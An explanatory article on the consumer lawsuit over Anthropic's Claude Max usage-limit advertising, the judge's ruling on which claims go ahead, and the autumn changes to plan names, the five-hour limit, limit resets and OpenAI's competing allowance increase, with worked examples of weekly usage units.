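Anthropic pointed out that it disclosed the limits on its website, and that one of the main sales pages had an asterisk after "more usage". Tse was not persuaded, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026). The explanation that the multiples applied per session was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages".

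By then a second subscriber, Solomon Smith, had joined the case, and the plaintiffs had added breach of contract claims. The table is based on Constantin's account of the ruling.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | Goes ahead |
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead |
| California's consumer remedies law, Smith | Goes ahead |
| California's consumer remedies law, Kahn | Dismissed, but Kahn can add detail |
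| State laws on unfair practices and false advertising | Dismissed |
| Unfairly tightening limits during a billing period | Dismissed |

The consumer remedies law protects people who buy for personal use. Kahn's own claim under it failed because Kahn had not given enough detail to show that the purchase was for personal use. The same problem could affect many Claude Code subscribers who pay for their own plan but use it at work.

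Tse did not find that Anthropic had deceived anyone. At this stage a judge has to assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, and courts rarely dismiss this kind of consumer claim so early. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the advertising misled buyers and cost them money, and the court has not yet approved the class. Tse also let the plaintiffs revise the dismissed claims. The November order seems to be the latest ruling in the case.

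Anthropic now states that the $200 plan provides ten times Pro's weekly usage, which leaves little doubt about the disputed claim that it provides less than 20 times. The $100 plan now provides five times Pro's weekly usage, which is what Kahn says its name promised. The claim about that plan therefore depends on its earlier weekly limit, and the evidence that this was 3.5 times Pro's is more than a year old.

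Kahn filed the lawsuit in June, and Anthropic asked for dismissal two weeks before the new limit began, so the suit is not about the September cut. The most closely related claim, which Tse dismissed, was about tightening limits during a billing period. September 14 fell partway through the month that most subscribers had paid for. A similar claim about September would probably be harder to win, because Anthropic had told subscribers all along that the extra allowance was temporary.

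### Max and Ultra

Anthropic announced the new names on October 30, a week before the ruling. Max 5x became Max and Max 20x became Ultra. Prices and weekly allowances stayed the same, according to EconoTimes, and existing subscribers did not have to do anything.

The new plan names no longer contain a multiple. On its help page for the $100 plan, Anthropic promises five times Pro's usage "every five hours and every week", which rules out the old misunderstanding. For Ultra, it gives only a weekly figure, ten times Pro's usage. A five-hour multiple would make little sense for Ultra because Anthropic also removed the five-hour limit for Ultra accounts it had verified. Pro and Max subscribers still have that limit.

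Anthropic says the verification is meant to prevent fraud and abuse. By November 1 it had published a help page, *What is the Ultra plan?*, which 林 summarized. The system checks an account automatically, using information such as its payment history, and Anthropic does not say how long this takes. Confirming a phone number at checkout is a separate step and does not lift the limit. Subscribers can tell they have passed when the "Current session" bar disappears from their usage settings. 梦瑶 (2026) reports in *Claude宣布取消5小时限制！首批Ultra用户已“解封”* that most existing subscribers got the change on the first day.

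A new customer who buys Ultra for an urgent job may therefore still hit the five-hour limit at first. IT之家's *Anthropic Claude Max 20x 订阅更名 Ultra，已验证账户无五小时限制* (2026) reported that Anthropic sells the plan only by the month, so there is no annual discount.

### Who could do more work after October 30

Removing the five-hour limit let some Ultra subscribers use more of their weekly allowance, though the allowance itself did not grow. For example, a developer who used Claude Code only three days a week, for eight hours a day, had parts of two five-hour sessions each day, or six sessions a week. At the 15 units per session used in the earlier examples, the developer could use at most 90 units, even though the weekly limit was 125. If the developer had 120 units of work, the last 30 had to wait. On a verified Ultra account, all 120 now fit into the same three days.

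Someone who was already using all 125 units could now use them faster, but gained nothing else. For example, a developer might start agents at the weekly reset at 9:00 on Monday and leave them running, using 15 units every two hours. With the five-hour limit, the weekly allowance would last until about 1:40 on Wednesday morning. Without it, the allowance would run out at about 1:40 on Tuesday morning, a day earlier, and the developer would wait more than six days for the next reset.

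The five-hour limit was annoying, but it also stopped a badly supervised agent from using up the weekly allowance overnight. Ultra subscribers now have to watch for that themselves. The separate weekly cap on Fable models still applies, so an agent running on Fable would reach that cap first and leave the rest of the allowance for other models.

The change also gives $100 plan subscribers a new reason to upgrade. 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026) quotes an X user who joked that Fable would use up the five-hour limit so quickly that the only solution was to buy the $200 plan. For the extra $100, a subscriber gets twice the weekly usage and, once verified, no five-hour limit.

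### Limit resets

By late November, Anthropic was also offering limit resets. A subscriber who has one can use it to refill either the five-hour limit or the weekly limits, according to Anthropic's help page for the Max plan. This is the only autumn change that could restore some of the weekly usage lost in September.

A single weekly reset adds 125 units if a subscriber uses it when the allowance has just run out. That equals what someone who had used the full promotional limit lost in five weeks. If half the allowance remains, the reset adds only 62.5 units. A weekly reset is therefore most useful when the allowance is gone and the next scheduled reset is still days away.

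How much this is worth depends on how often subscribers get a reset, and the Max help page does not give a number or a schedule. A subscriber who got one every five weeks and used it at the right moment would again average 150 units a week, as in the summer. A one-time reset would add usage once without raising the ongoing limit.

The same page lists monthly credits for the Claude API as a benefit of the Max, Ultra and Team plans. The credits pay for usage at API rates and do not raise the weekly limit. The page does not give their amount, so their value to a Claude Code user is unclear.

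### The August promise

In the reply that disclosed the 17% cut, Anthropic promised changes that would make it "feel like you're getting more from Claude", with more visibility and control. The end of the five-hour limit fits the first part of that promise almost literally, because Ultra subscribers are interrupted less often but have the same weekly limit.

Anthropic made its limits slightly more transparent. Buyers can now compare the weekly allowances of the three individual plans, which they previously had to work out from old emails or their own logs. But Anthropic still hasn't published the size of Pro's allowance, so the multiples mainly help people who already have Pro and can see how far it goes, rather than new customers.

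The changes gave more control mainly to Ultra subscribers, who can now choose when in the week to use their allowance. Pro subscribers lost the same share of their weekly limit in September, but Anthropic didn't rename their plan or ease their five-hour limit. Limit resets would give more people some control if Anthropic offered them regularly.

None of the October changes raised the standing weekly limit, and it doesn't seem to have risen by early December. A developer who needed 150 units a week in the summer is still 25 units short, unless a reset covers the difference.

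### OpenAI's increase a day earlier

The day before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI doubled the Codex and ChatGPT Work allowances on its Pro 100, 200 and 500 plans and on Business Premium, according to 智东西. 梦瑶 instead mentioned a doubling for subscribers to OpenAI's Plus plan. The two reports appeared within hours of each other and may each have described part of a larger change.

If the doubling applied to total usage, it helped heavy users much more than anything Anthropic did that week. But developers can't tell from the doubling alone which plan allows more work, because the two companies start from different allowances and their models use different numbers of tokens for the same task.

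Sottiaux, the head of Codex, replied to Anthropic's post that it would be better to announce a 28-day reset period. A 28-day limit would solve a problem that Anthropic's changes left in place, though 智东西 took the reply as a competitive jab. The developer in the earlier example uses 100 units a week for three weeks and needs 150 in the fourth, before a release, for a total of 450. The September limit of 125 units a week allows 500 over the same four weeks. With a single 28-day allowance of 500, the developer would not run out, but under the weekly limit they have to wait for the next reset to use the last 25 units they need.
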